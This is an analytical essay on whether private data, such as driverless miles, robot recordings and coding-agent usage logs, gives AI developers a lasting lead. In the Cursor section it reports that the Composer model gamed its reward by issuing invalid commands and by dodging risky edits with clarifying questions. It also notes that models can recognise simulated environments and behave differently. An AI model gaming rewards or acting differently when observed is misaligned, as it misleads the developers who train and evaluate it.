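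In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit". It argues that driverless operation exposes situations that human supervisors "unconsciously smooth over". For example, a Tesla owner might slow down early for confusing roadworks, so the software would never have to get through them by itself. Waymo has an obvious interest in this argument, and its own scaling study shows that a model can learn a lot from human driving alone. Driverless miles may be more useful for finding a system's mistakes than for teaching it the basics.

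### What generated scenes can replace

Simulation reduces the need to wait for dangerous events on the road. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, but the other cars don't react to the software's driving. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts when its car brakes or swerves. It also uses a separate AI model, called a critic, to look for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars drive on roads each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

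Newer simulators generate scenes that nobody has recorded. *Architecture Overview*, an independent guide to Waymo's technology, describes a generator that can change the weather, redraw a junction or replay a drive along a different route. It can also create floods, tornadoes or an elephant in the road, with matching lidar readings, because it learned from ordinary video what such things look like.

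One real near-miss can therefore become thousands of training examples at different speeds and in different weather. If the generator gets most of its knowledge from general video, a rival with a good video model can make similar scenes without Waymo's fleet. The reinforcement learning result from Jeon and colleagues shows a similar substitution on a small scale, since practice in a simulator outperformed imitation of more recorded driving.

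But a developer still needs real records to check the simulator. A simulator can generate a cyclist who turns across traffic, but the developer needs to know how often cyclists do that and how they react when a car hesitates. If simulated cyclists always give way, a model trained with them will learn to drive too boldly. Real driving also reveals events that engineers didn't think to simulate. Simulation therefore makes a large collection of rare events less valuable, but a small, accurate stream of real ones remains important.

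### Miles as proof of safety

Driverless miles can also show that a car is safe enough to release, which simulation cannot easily do. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have about 0.21 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles. An average human driver would go five million miles without such a crash about a third of the time, so a car that did the same might just have been lucky. A company needs roughly 14 million miles without one to bring that chance below 5 percent.

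Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the 271.3 million miles its cars have driven, while its cars had about three. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, also examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, although its rate was higher in Austin.

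Tesla's public evidence is thinner than Waymo's. Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" over its 380,000 driverless miles in July, but the benchmark for human drivers in Austin implies only about one crash with any injury over that distance. Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles through February 2026, which Electrek put at about four times the human rate in similar conditions. That comparison may be unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi operators have to report minor contacts that human drivers often don't report. Tesla's 12 billion supervised miles don't show how safe the software is on its own, because they reflect the software and an attentive owner together.

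A rival can buy chips and generate simulated scenes, but it still has to drive real miles to establish a safety record. Running more cars shortens the wait, so the need for real miles is a smaller barrier than a five-year patient trial. Driving 14 million miles takes about six months at 558,000 miles a week, and less than four weeks at Waymo's second-quarter pace.

### Other explanations for Waymo's lead

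Waymo's initial lead cannot have come from its records of driverless driving, because it had not yet accumulated many driverless miles when it started rider-only trips in Phoenix in 2020. Those records may have helped it improve and expand since then, through the data feedback loop that Waymo calls its "flywheel".

Waymo gives much of the credit to its engineering. It combines cameras, lidar and radar, prepares detailed maps before opening in a city, and uses a separate onboard system to reject any planned path that breaks a traffic law or risks a collision. Tesla relies on cameras and a single neural network that turns images into steering (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo argues that its 200 million miles prove that cameras are not enough. Those miles show that the three sensors work well together, but they don't show how a car with cameras alone would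 have performed, because Waymo's cars used all three.

Waymo also had an early start and a rich parent company. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and it uses Google's Gemini models to train the part of its system that interprets unusual scenes. It raised $16 billion in 2026, according to the profile *Waymo*. But Tesla held $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so lack of money probably didn't hold it back, although it also has to pay for car factories, robots and chips.

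Some of these advantages slow Waymo's expansion. Lidar adds hardware to each car, and Waymo maps a city before it carries passengers there. Tesla could expand faster if its cameras are good enough, because its customers have already bought the cars.

### Tesla's case that its fleet will win in the end

Tesla's growth in late 2026 is its best evidence so far. If its weekly driverless mileage grew by 10 percent a week from 558,000 miles, it would reach Waymo's second-quarter average in about 20 weeks, or in about 11 weeks at 20 percent. Such growth rarely lasts, and Waymo is expanding too. But after years behind Waymo, Tesla multiplied its total driverless mileage about fivefold in the ten weeks from late July to the end of September, so the gap in weekly mileage may not last long.

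A much bigger change would come if customers' cars could drive without supervision. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla promised this in October for the following year. If 1.74 million subscribers each let their car drive 20 miles a week unsupervised, the fleet would cover 35 million driverless miles, about nine times Waymo's weekly average in the second quarter. Some cars may not qualify, since Tesla already gives owners with older onboard computers a reduced version of the software.

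Tesla's past predictions are a reason for caution. Musk indicated that six billion supervised miles would be enough for driving without supervision, then raised the figure to 10 billion, according to Electrek. The fleet passed 10 billion in May 2026, but owners still have to watch the road. More miles may have helped, but they have not produced unsupervised driving as soon as Musk expected.

Waymo's lead in public driverless service appears durable after about six years, but comparing Waymo with Tesla cannot show how much of that lead comes from private data, because the companies differ in sensors, maps, software, money and age. Their published crash figures also cover different roads and count different events. Waymo could measure the value of its driverless records by training the same model with and without them, as the OpenFold3 team did with private protein structures, but its 2025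 study excluded those records.

Tesla's promise for 2027 will provide a better test, although success would be more informative than failure. If ordinary Teslas drive safely without supervision, then cameras and billions of supervised miles are a good enough substitute for Waymo's approach. If they don't, the cause could be the cameras, the older computers or the software as easily as the data.

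## Is robot experience scarce enough to separate developers?

Tesla collects driving records from people who would have been driving anyway. Robot developers had no such by-product, because hardly anyone steers a robot arm in daily life. They also had nothing like web text, which already contains the next word that a language model has to produce. A robot model has to produce movements, so it needs examples that link what a robot sensed, how it moved and what happened next.

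Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the start-up Physical Intelligence say in Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task* that the internet offers no free data on robot actions, so the company has to create its own. OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020 partly because robot data was limited, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026).

### Five ways to make robot data

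The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from a distance while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands that a robot model has to learn from. The start-up Generalist AI points out that the operator cannot feel what the gripper touches, has a poor view and has to cope with a delay, so the movements are slow and hesitant. Each hour of teleoperation also requires both a robot and a person. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics puts the running cost of its humanoid at $10 to $12 an hour, compared with about $30 an hour for human labour. An hour of teleoperation would therefore cost roughly $40, not including the work of setting up the scene and checking the recording.

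A person can also do the task by hand while wearing or holding a device that records it. Generalist uses handheld grippers, and Genesis AI, a Paris start-up, pairs a recording glove with human-sized robotic hands, according to *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026). The wearer feels the objects and works at normal speed in real kitchens and warehouses. The recording doesn't capture the robot's reach, weight and motors, so the developer still needs some robot data to fit the model to a particular machine. The main cost is the wearer's time.

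Ordinary video costs much less than robot data, and there is far more of it. It shows how objects move but not how hard anyone gripped them, and hands often hide the point of contact. Runway, a New York company known for AI-generated video, has nevertheless released Praxis-1, an open-weight robot model trained mostly on third-person video (Le Fil Robotique, *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique*, 2026). If such models become good enough, robot developers will have less private data to protect, because anyone can collect video.

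In a simulation, software models both the robot and the objects, so a developer can record every position and force exactly and repeat an attempt thousands of times, paying only for the computing. But software imitates some physics badly, such as friction and the behavior of cloth and cables. Scenes also take work to build, though Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, expects general AI models to take over much of that work.

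Robots already working for customers can record what they do. These records include real failures and human interventions, and the customer helps pay for them. However, they cover only tasks that robots can already attempt, and a robot that packs boxes all day produces repetitive data.

### Generalist's half a million hours

Former Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics staff lead Generalist, which has published the most detailed account of what large-scale collection can achieve. In November 2025 it announced its GEN-0 model, trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. It was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* includes a scaling law for the error a fine-tuned model makes when it predicts the next action:

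L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded action sequences in the original training, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. This is the simple learning curve error = a × D^(−b), with α in place of b and no floor. The curve held for every task Generalist measured, and models with more pretraining also succeeded more often in blind comparisons on real robots. A model with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six and seven billion parameters kept improving, so a rival would need computing power as well as recordings.

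The same announcement includes a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". If that is true, it weakens the case that data will keep rivals out, because Generalist got its hours by handing out devices and paying for time. It also worked with outside collection firms, which it calls data foundry partners, and rivals may be able to hire them too. Generalist compared eight datasets collected with three of these partners and found that the best gave a prediction error only about 4 percent lower than the worst. With α at 0.2, a rival could make up that difference with about a fifth more data.

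GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with more than 500,000 hours of training data. Its pretraining used no robot data, and it then needed about an hour of robot data to learn each new task. Generalist compared GEN-1's success rates on three tasks with those of GEN-0 and of a version of GEN-0 trained from scratch on each task.

| Task | GEN-0 from scratch | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
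| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The jump from 19 to 64 percent is the better evidence for the value of the recordings, since the main difference between those two models is the pretraining. The jump from 64 to 99 percent had several causes. Besides more data, Generalist used more computing power, better training methods, reinforcement learning and human guidance. If α were 0.2, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would cut prediction error by only about 12 percent, whereas failures fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. Prediction error and task failure are different measures, and small improvements in each movement can add up over a long task. Still, it is hard to believe that less than doubling the data caused most of the drop in failures.

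Generalist chose the tasks and ran these tests itself, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99 percent on everything it tried. The Shanghai robot maker Elite Robots (2026) said in a press release that it had supported the data collection and validation on its own robot arms, but it is a commercial partner, not an independent tester.

Generalist's GEN-1.5 followed in August 2026. It can attempt a new task after seeing a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Generalist reports in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that the model averaged a 59 percent success rate across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83 percent. Generalist again ran the tests itself, and describes skills learned from one demonstration as brittle.

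GEN-1.5 could also follow a simulated demonstration, although it had never trained on simulated data. Generalist recorded some tasks in a simulator and gave the recordings to the model, and a physical robot then did the tasks with objects of different sizes in different places. For simple tasks, a developer with a strong basic model may therefore need to collect almost no new data. Its advantage lies in the large dataset behind that model, and the size of that advantage depends on how much a rival would have to pay to assemble a similar one.

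### What half a million hours would cost a rival

Robot developers seldom publish what they pay for data, so any estimate must assume a price. The $30 an hour for human labour is a reasonable lower figure for someone wearing a cheap device. An upper figure of $100 allows for supervision, equipment, storage and useless recordings.

500,000 hours × $30 = $15 million

500,000 hours × $100 = $50 million

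These sums are small beside what the companies have raised. Generalist raised about $140 million in its early rounds, according to Sacra, and $400 million in June 2026 (Dotson, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation*, 2026). It raised about $198 million more in August, according to a securities filing cited in 智东西's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026). At these prices, its dataset would have cost 2 to 7 percent of that total. Genesis raised $500 million in one round in November (Dina, *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*, 2026) and could rebuild the dataset with 3 to 10 percent of it. Governments can pay as well, and China already funds robot training centres.

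A rival could collect 500,000 hours of data in six months with about 480 people working 40 hours a week. If Generalist kept adding 10,000 hours a week, it would have about 760,000 by then, and with α at 0.2 its error would be only about 8 percent lower than the rival's.

The estimate leaves out some of what a rival would need besides labor. Generalist had to install dedicated internet lines, build its own upload machines and process dozens of petabytes. It also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the number of hours, so a rival that sent 480 people to fold towels in one warehouse would waste most of its money. A rival would have to learn what to record, as Generalist did by trial and error. That might double the bill or add a year, but a company with half a billion dollars could manage both.

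### Can a general model manage without robot data?

A rival may not need to match the dataset. OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024 and disbanded it again in November 2026, this time because its general models controlled robots surprisingly well. It moved the researchers to other teams, and Shao reports that it still intends to build robots.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, changed OpenAI's mind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra looked at camera images and chose where each gripper should move next, with no robot training for the test. It succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts, while the best of 40 specialised robot models averaged 19.3 percent. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 percent with the same setup.

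The average combines sharply different results across types of task. On open-ended tasks, such as arranging blocks to solve an equation, Astra succeeded 31 percent of the time, and none of the leading robot models reached 5 percent. On tasks that needed precision, it succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the best robot model. Astra also had an unfair advantage because Zhang and colleagues gave it written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring stages, which the robot models had not received.

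Tests on physical robots show the same strengths and weaknesses, but also rapid progress. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, found that Astra completed 40 percent of its real-world attempts without having seen an example, and 11.1 percent of simulated tasks that required exact alignment. The robotics company XDOF runs a harder test of 16 two-armed tasks, each attempted 30 times. The original Astra scored 19.6 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2 percent two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

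Speed is a bigger obstacle. In Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra took about 40 seconds per call to control a simulated humanoid. Thirty seconds of walking needed 250 calls, or almost three hours, with the simulation paused during each call. In another trial, putting a pen into a holder took four hours and cost $55, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), while a BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part. A robot model trained on physical data is small enough to react many times a second.

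Combining the two kinds of model partly overcomes this. Galbot paired Astra with π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence whose parameters are public, and the pair succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on part of RoboDojo. In a test that 数智前线 describes, using Astra to check the actions a robot model proposed raised the success rate from 5.8 to 25.8 percent without new data. A new developer could set up either arrangement by subscribing to Astra and downloading a free robot model.

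Astra's training data may include recordings from the robotics team that OpenAI ran while developing the model. Astra's scores also don't show that it can replace a model like GEN-1, which does simple jobs almost perfectly after an hour of practice. In a small trial for *VICTR* (2026), a study of robot learning, Astra always identified the right objects, but specialised robot models were better at handling them. Demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5 in the same trial. The researchers suggest that Astra might learn more from its own attempts if someone told it which ones had worked.

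### Do working robots start a data feedback loop?

Paying to collect robot data, like paying for laboratory work, does not start a feedback loop. Robots that earn money for customers might start one, if a better model brings in more customers and their robots supply more data to improve it.

Physical Intelligence has gone furthest in testing this idea in public. It released the parameters of its first model, π0, in February 2025, and has also released those of π0.5, so rivals can build on what it learned from its early robots. Since October 2026 it has offered its newest models only as a service on its own computers. Customers upload recordings from their robots, fine-tune a model and run it over the internet. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company says that the more people use its models, the more it learns about improving them. It seems to be relying on what it learns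 from continued use for its advantage, while giving away some of what it learned earlier.

A robot model that simply copied its own past behaviour would repeat its mistakes, so learning from working robots needs a different method. Physical Intelligence uses failed attempts in two ways. An expert can take control when the robot goes wrong and show it how to recover. The model can also practise by reinforcement learning, using the final outcome of an attempt to estimate which of its actions helped. Physical Intelligence (2025), in *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, reports that combining these methods more than doubled the work done per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. The tasks included folding laundry in real homes and making espresso.

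The best evidence that customers' data improves the model comes from two firms that use the model. Weave has robots folding clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, with remote staff who step in when a fold goes wrong. It compared two versions of the model π0.6, one of which had Weave's recordings in its basic training. That version missed 42 percent fewer grasps and needed 50 percent fewer interventions per load. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, found that adding its data let them pack more items an hour. Physical Intelligence (2026) published both accounts. The comparisons are fair because only the data changed, but both firms reported their own results.

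Fewer interventions could bring in more customers by lowering the price. If a remote worker costs $30 an hour and supervises five robots, supervision adds $6 to the cost of each robot-hour. Halving interventions would let the same worker supervise ten robots, reducing the added cost to $3. This effect may be stronger than in web search, because a warehouse manager compares the price of each packed order. But nobody has yet shown that fewer interventions attract more customers this way. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that was seeking at least $1 billion from investors, who still fund its data.

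Weave's test also leaves open whether its laundry data helps anyone else or whether, in Hagiu and Wright's terms, the model learned only about one user. One result suggests the data may help others. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's π0.7 model folded clothes on a pair of industrial arms, although its folding data came only from much smaller robots. If skills carry over between machines that easily, a laundry robot's records may well be useful to a company with different robots, and Physical Intelligence is in a good position to pool them.

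Working robots could soon record more hours of data than paid collectors. Two hundred robots each running 50 hours a week would record 10,000 hours, as much as Generalist was adding each week in late 2025, and Ultra says it is heading for hundreds of deployments. But Generalist's emphasis on variety suggests that 10,000 hours of order packing would be much less useful than 10,000 hours spread over thousands of homes and workplaces, just as most of Tesla's uneventful miles add little. A developer would need many different customers to get that variety, and Physical Intelligence's early users range from kitchens to a wheel loader in Utah.

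Its customers could also give the same recordings to a competitor or train their own model. Whoever runs the robots at a particular site may have the strongest position. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, O'Shei (2026) reports MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake's point that companies on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets cannot reproduce. A rival cannot buy such records from a collection firm and would have to win the factory's contract to make its own. That could protect a supplier at one plant for years without giving it any lead at the next.

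## Do the users of AI agents give their developer a private training advantage?

A factory robot produces records of one plant, whereas the developer of a coding agent can collect records of a huge amount of real work from its subscribers every day, without owning any machines except servers. Many of these records also show whether the user kept the result. If such records improve an agent a lot, and rivals have no good substitute, the most popular agent should keep improving faster than the others.

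### What a deployed agent records

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent's developer can log the request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the changes it made. The developer can also log what the programmer does next, such as keeping the changes, rewriting part of them, undoing them or complaining. To use these records for reinforcement learning, the developer has to turn them into a score, and every way of doing so has a weakness.

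| What the log contains | Possible score | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts or ignores a suggestion | Plus or minus | People accept code they have not read |
| An edit is still in the code some time later | Plus | Nobody may have looked at it since |
| The user's next message is a complaint | Minus | Users who give up may not complain |
| The program's tests pass | Plus | Tests miss faults, and agents can cheat |

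A developer can run tests without any users, but has to get the other signals from people.

### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor, which SpaceX bought for $60 billion in August 2026 according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, has described two systems that learn from live use. The simpler one is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues explain that Tab can then earn 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for showing none. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

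0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should show a suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance, which has an expected score of 0.15, but not one with a 10 percent chance, which has an expected score of −0.15. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor then changes the model's parameters in the direction given by the policy gradient:

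∇J = E[R × ∇ log π(a|s)]

J is the average score that Cursor wants to raise, π(a|s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, and R is the score that the suggestion earned. The update makes high-scoring suggestions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. E is an average over suggestions from the current model, so once Cursor changes the model, users' feedback on the old version no longer fits the formula. Cursor then has to release the new version and collect new feedback, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

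The resulting Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28 percent larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 old suggestions, they would have accepted about 25 of the 79 that replaced them, and the number of unwanted suggestions would have fallen from 75 to about 54. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which spares programmers some distraction but is a smaller achievement than readers might infer from the 28 percent figure.

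Composer, the model that Cursor built for its agent, learns in a similar way from longer pieces of work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into scores and updates all the model's parameters. It then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

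Cursor tested the results by giving different users different versions. With the improved Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also came 10.3 percent faster, which may partly explain the drop in complaints. The account doesn't give the number of cycles that produced these gains.

Composer also exploited flaws in its scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid negative scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began avoiding risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. A rival that copies only the basic training method will probably have to discover such flaws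 for itself.

### How long a lead in users lasts

Users' verdicts on an old version of a model are of limited use for training the next one, so a developer has to keep collecting new ones. A rival with equally many users could start the same cycle of collection and training today without matching Cursor's years of logs. Cursor would keep the improvements already in its model, but its old logs would not make each new cycle more productive.

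Volume matters more when a company is small. Suppose half of an agent's edits normally survive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.28 percent improvement, a developer has to compare about 31,000 edits from the old version with as many from the new one. A start-up whose agent makes 1,000 edits a day would need two months to collect them, while a company with a million edits a day would need an hour and a half. Ten million a day would cut that to nine minutes, but the difference hardly matters when a training cycle takes five hours. Training needs far more data than this comparison, but the pattern is probably similar, in that all large developers can run the cycle and small ones can't.

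The method is not secret either. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation in which a code editor reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user does something else or waits ten seconds.

GitHub, which has millions of users, has also improved its completions with a custom model. *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate and 20 percent more accepted and retained characters. GitHub trained its next-edit suggestions using an automatic grader it built, which can judge suggestions on unlabelled code. If such graders are good enough, they replace some of the judgments that otherwise only users could supply.

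An opinion essay, From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data*, argues more broadly that a lead gained from user feedback does not last. Human feedback gave ChatGPT its friendly manner in 2022, and every major lab soon had an assistant that sounded the same. The essay attributes this partly to labs training on a leader's outputs, and argues that a skill becomes easier to imitate once one developer has made it work. But a manner of speaking is easier to copy than the judgement behind good software, because it shows up in every reply, while that judgement is hard to recover from the finished code.

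### Practice tasks that need no users

Developers can also train agents in reinforcement learning environments, where an agent works on a task and a grader scores the result. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. A typical coding environment holds a program with a bug and some tests that fail, and the grader checks whether the agent's fix makes them pass. Other environments copy a website or a spreadsheet program, so that the grader can compare the agent's answer with a known one.

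A good training task must be hard but possible. Some training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if all attempts succeed or all fail. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, an agent has about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Once the agent succeeds about 70 percent of the time, the developer may move on to harder tasks, so the supply of tasks has to keep growing.

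Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say this works very well for coding because a developer can closely simulate a programmer's computer, but that simulating the programmer is much harder. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes recognize that its environment is simulated and behave differently. Tests also don't show which of several working solutions is easiest to maintain, which users notice but graders often miss.

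Real use therefore still helps with coding, but mostly by refining skills that an agent can learn without it. Cursor can also use its records to choose realistic practice tasks, and this may matter more than the verdicts.

### Tasks without an answer key

A developer cannot write a test for whether a research direction is promising or whether a contract protects the right interests. This makes reinforcement learning on practice tasks hard to apply, so users' judgements might matter much more for this kind of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared testable and untestable tasks in November 2026.

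METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete tasks of that length half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. METR has now added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

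The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could still change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

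Horizons are also shorter outside tidy software tasks. In January, METR (2026) noted that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of horizons at an 80 percent success rate with companies' measurements on their own staff's work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

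These gaps show where better data would be most valuable, but they don't show that users can supply it. The public models METR tests come from companies that already have enormous numbers of users, yet the models still fell short on judgement. Perhaps these companies have made little use of their records, or perhaps the records contain few good judgements. For example, someone who asks an agent for a research plan may not learn for a year whether it was any good.

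Longer tasks also produce fewer verdicts. A programmer who reviews ten edits an hour gives 80 verdicts in an eight-hour day, but one who gives an agent a day-long job gives only one. Cursor expects feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. If verdicts are scarce but informative, having more users might bring a bigger advantage than it does with short edits, though no developer has yet shown this.

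### Which users' records can a developer use?

Much of the work that needs judgement happens inside companies, and their contracts often keep it out of training. In 2025 OpenAI trained on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, but by default it excluded data from business customers and from programmers who built products on its models. Anthropic had not trained on ordinary consumer chats by default, but in August 2025 it asked users of its free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions. It extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. The change did not apply to business customers.

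Counting all of a developer's users therefore overstates its training data. A million people who ask for recipes may supply a great deal, while a bank whose analysts work with an agent all day supplies nothing. The rule can also split the records of a single task between companies. When a programmer uses Anthropic's model inside another company's coding tool, Anthropic processes the request under business terms, while the toolmaker sees whether the programmer kept the edit.

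Cursor also lets customers keep their records out of training while still using the product. Its $40-a-month Teams plan included a privacy mode for the whole team in September 2026, according to ChangeRadar's *Cursor*. Changes of ownership may make customers more careful about such settings. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a check that Cursor's engineers made before SpaceX's AI unit released a personal agent in August 2026.

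### What practice tasks and records of work cost

Developers can buy some of what their own users don't provide. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the trade in training data, puts AI labs' spending on data at more than $10 billion in 2025, with about five companies accounting for most of it. The sellers of reinforcement learning environments include specialised start-ups and older data suppliers such as Surge, Turing and Mercor. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Barber and Denain collected most of the prices for tasks and environments in the table below.

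AI developers can also buy records of real work. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, describes firms that help failing start-ups close down and sell their code, documents and messages to AI developers. Surge turns such archives into environments where agents can practise. In China, 黄 and 王 report in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) that AI developers pay for records of how people use other companies' AI products.

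| What the buyer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One practice task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website for agents to practise on | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 |
| One failed start-up's code | About $25,000 |
| The same start-up's documents and messages | Probably about $15,000 |
| Spirit Airlines' emails, messages and staff records | $10 million |
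| One record of a user's behaviour, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430) |
| One full recording of a work task, in China | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) |

Google outbid Mercor for Spirit Airlines' records in August 2026, during the airline's bankruptcy. The records include 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, and Google's bid came to less than two cents a message. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds.

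These prices are low for a large developer. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to five million tasks. Mechanize, an environment company, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so training on a task would cost more than buying it. OpenAI expected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

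Rivals often buy from the same suppliers. Surge took in about $1.2 billion in a year from customers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to All Global News' *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*. Mercor supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and has offered up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a failed start-up's records, according to 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据* (2026). The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, though that figure covers more than training environments.

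A developer can pay to keep a task to itself. Barber and Denain found that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones, which is roughly what a seller would earn by selling the same task to all of the five or so large buyers. Exclusivity therefore makes sense only if the lead is worth more than the task is worth to everyone else. A rival can still pay for a similar task.

No company has released a test that compares training on real records with the alternatives, so it is unclear how much real records help. 黄 and 王 report that AI developers now run such comparisons privately and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was messy. They also report that Mercor lost four terabytes of data in a breach, after which Meta paused its work with the company. A supplier that serves several rivals can therefore leak data that one of them paid to keep exclusive.

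The trade can also weaken an agent company's control over its own records. 黄 and 王 describe the founder of a profitable AI product who asked a friend at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, for advice. The friend told him to stop making products and sell data instead, and the price tempted him. If smaller companies sell their logs, a large developer can get usage data without having those users.

### Do the most popular agents lead?

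Developers measure usage differently, so they are hard to rank by it. Cursor counts Tab requests, while GitHub counts the programmers who use its completions. Independent tests are easier to compare, and Cursor is a good case because it is heavily used and has published a method for learning from that use.

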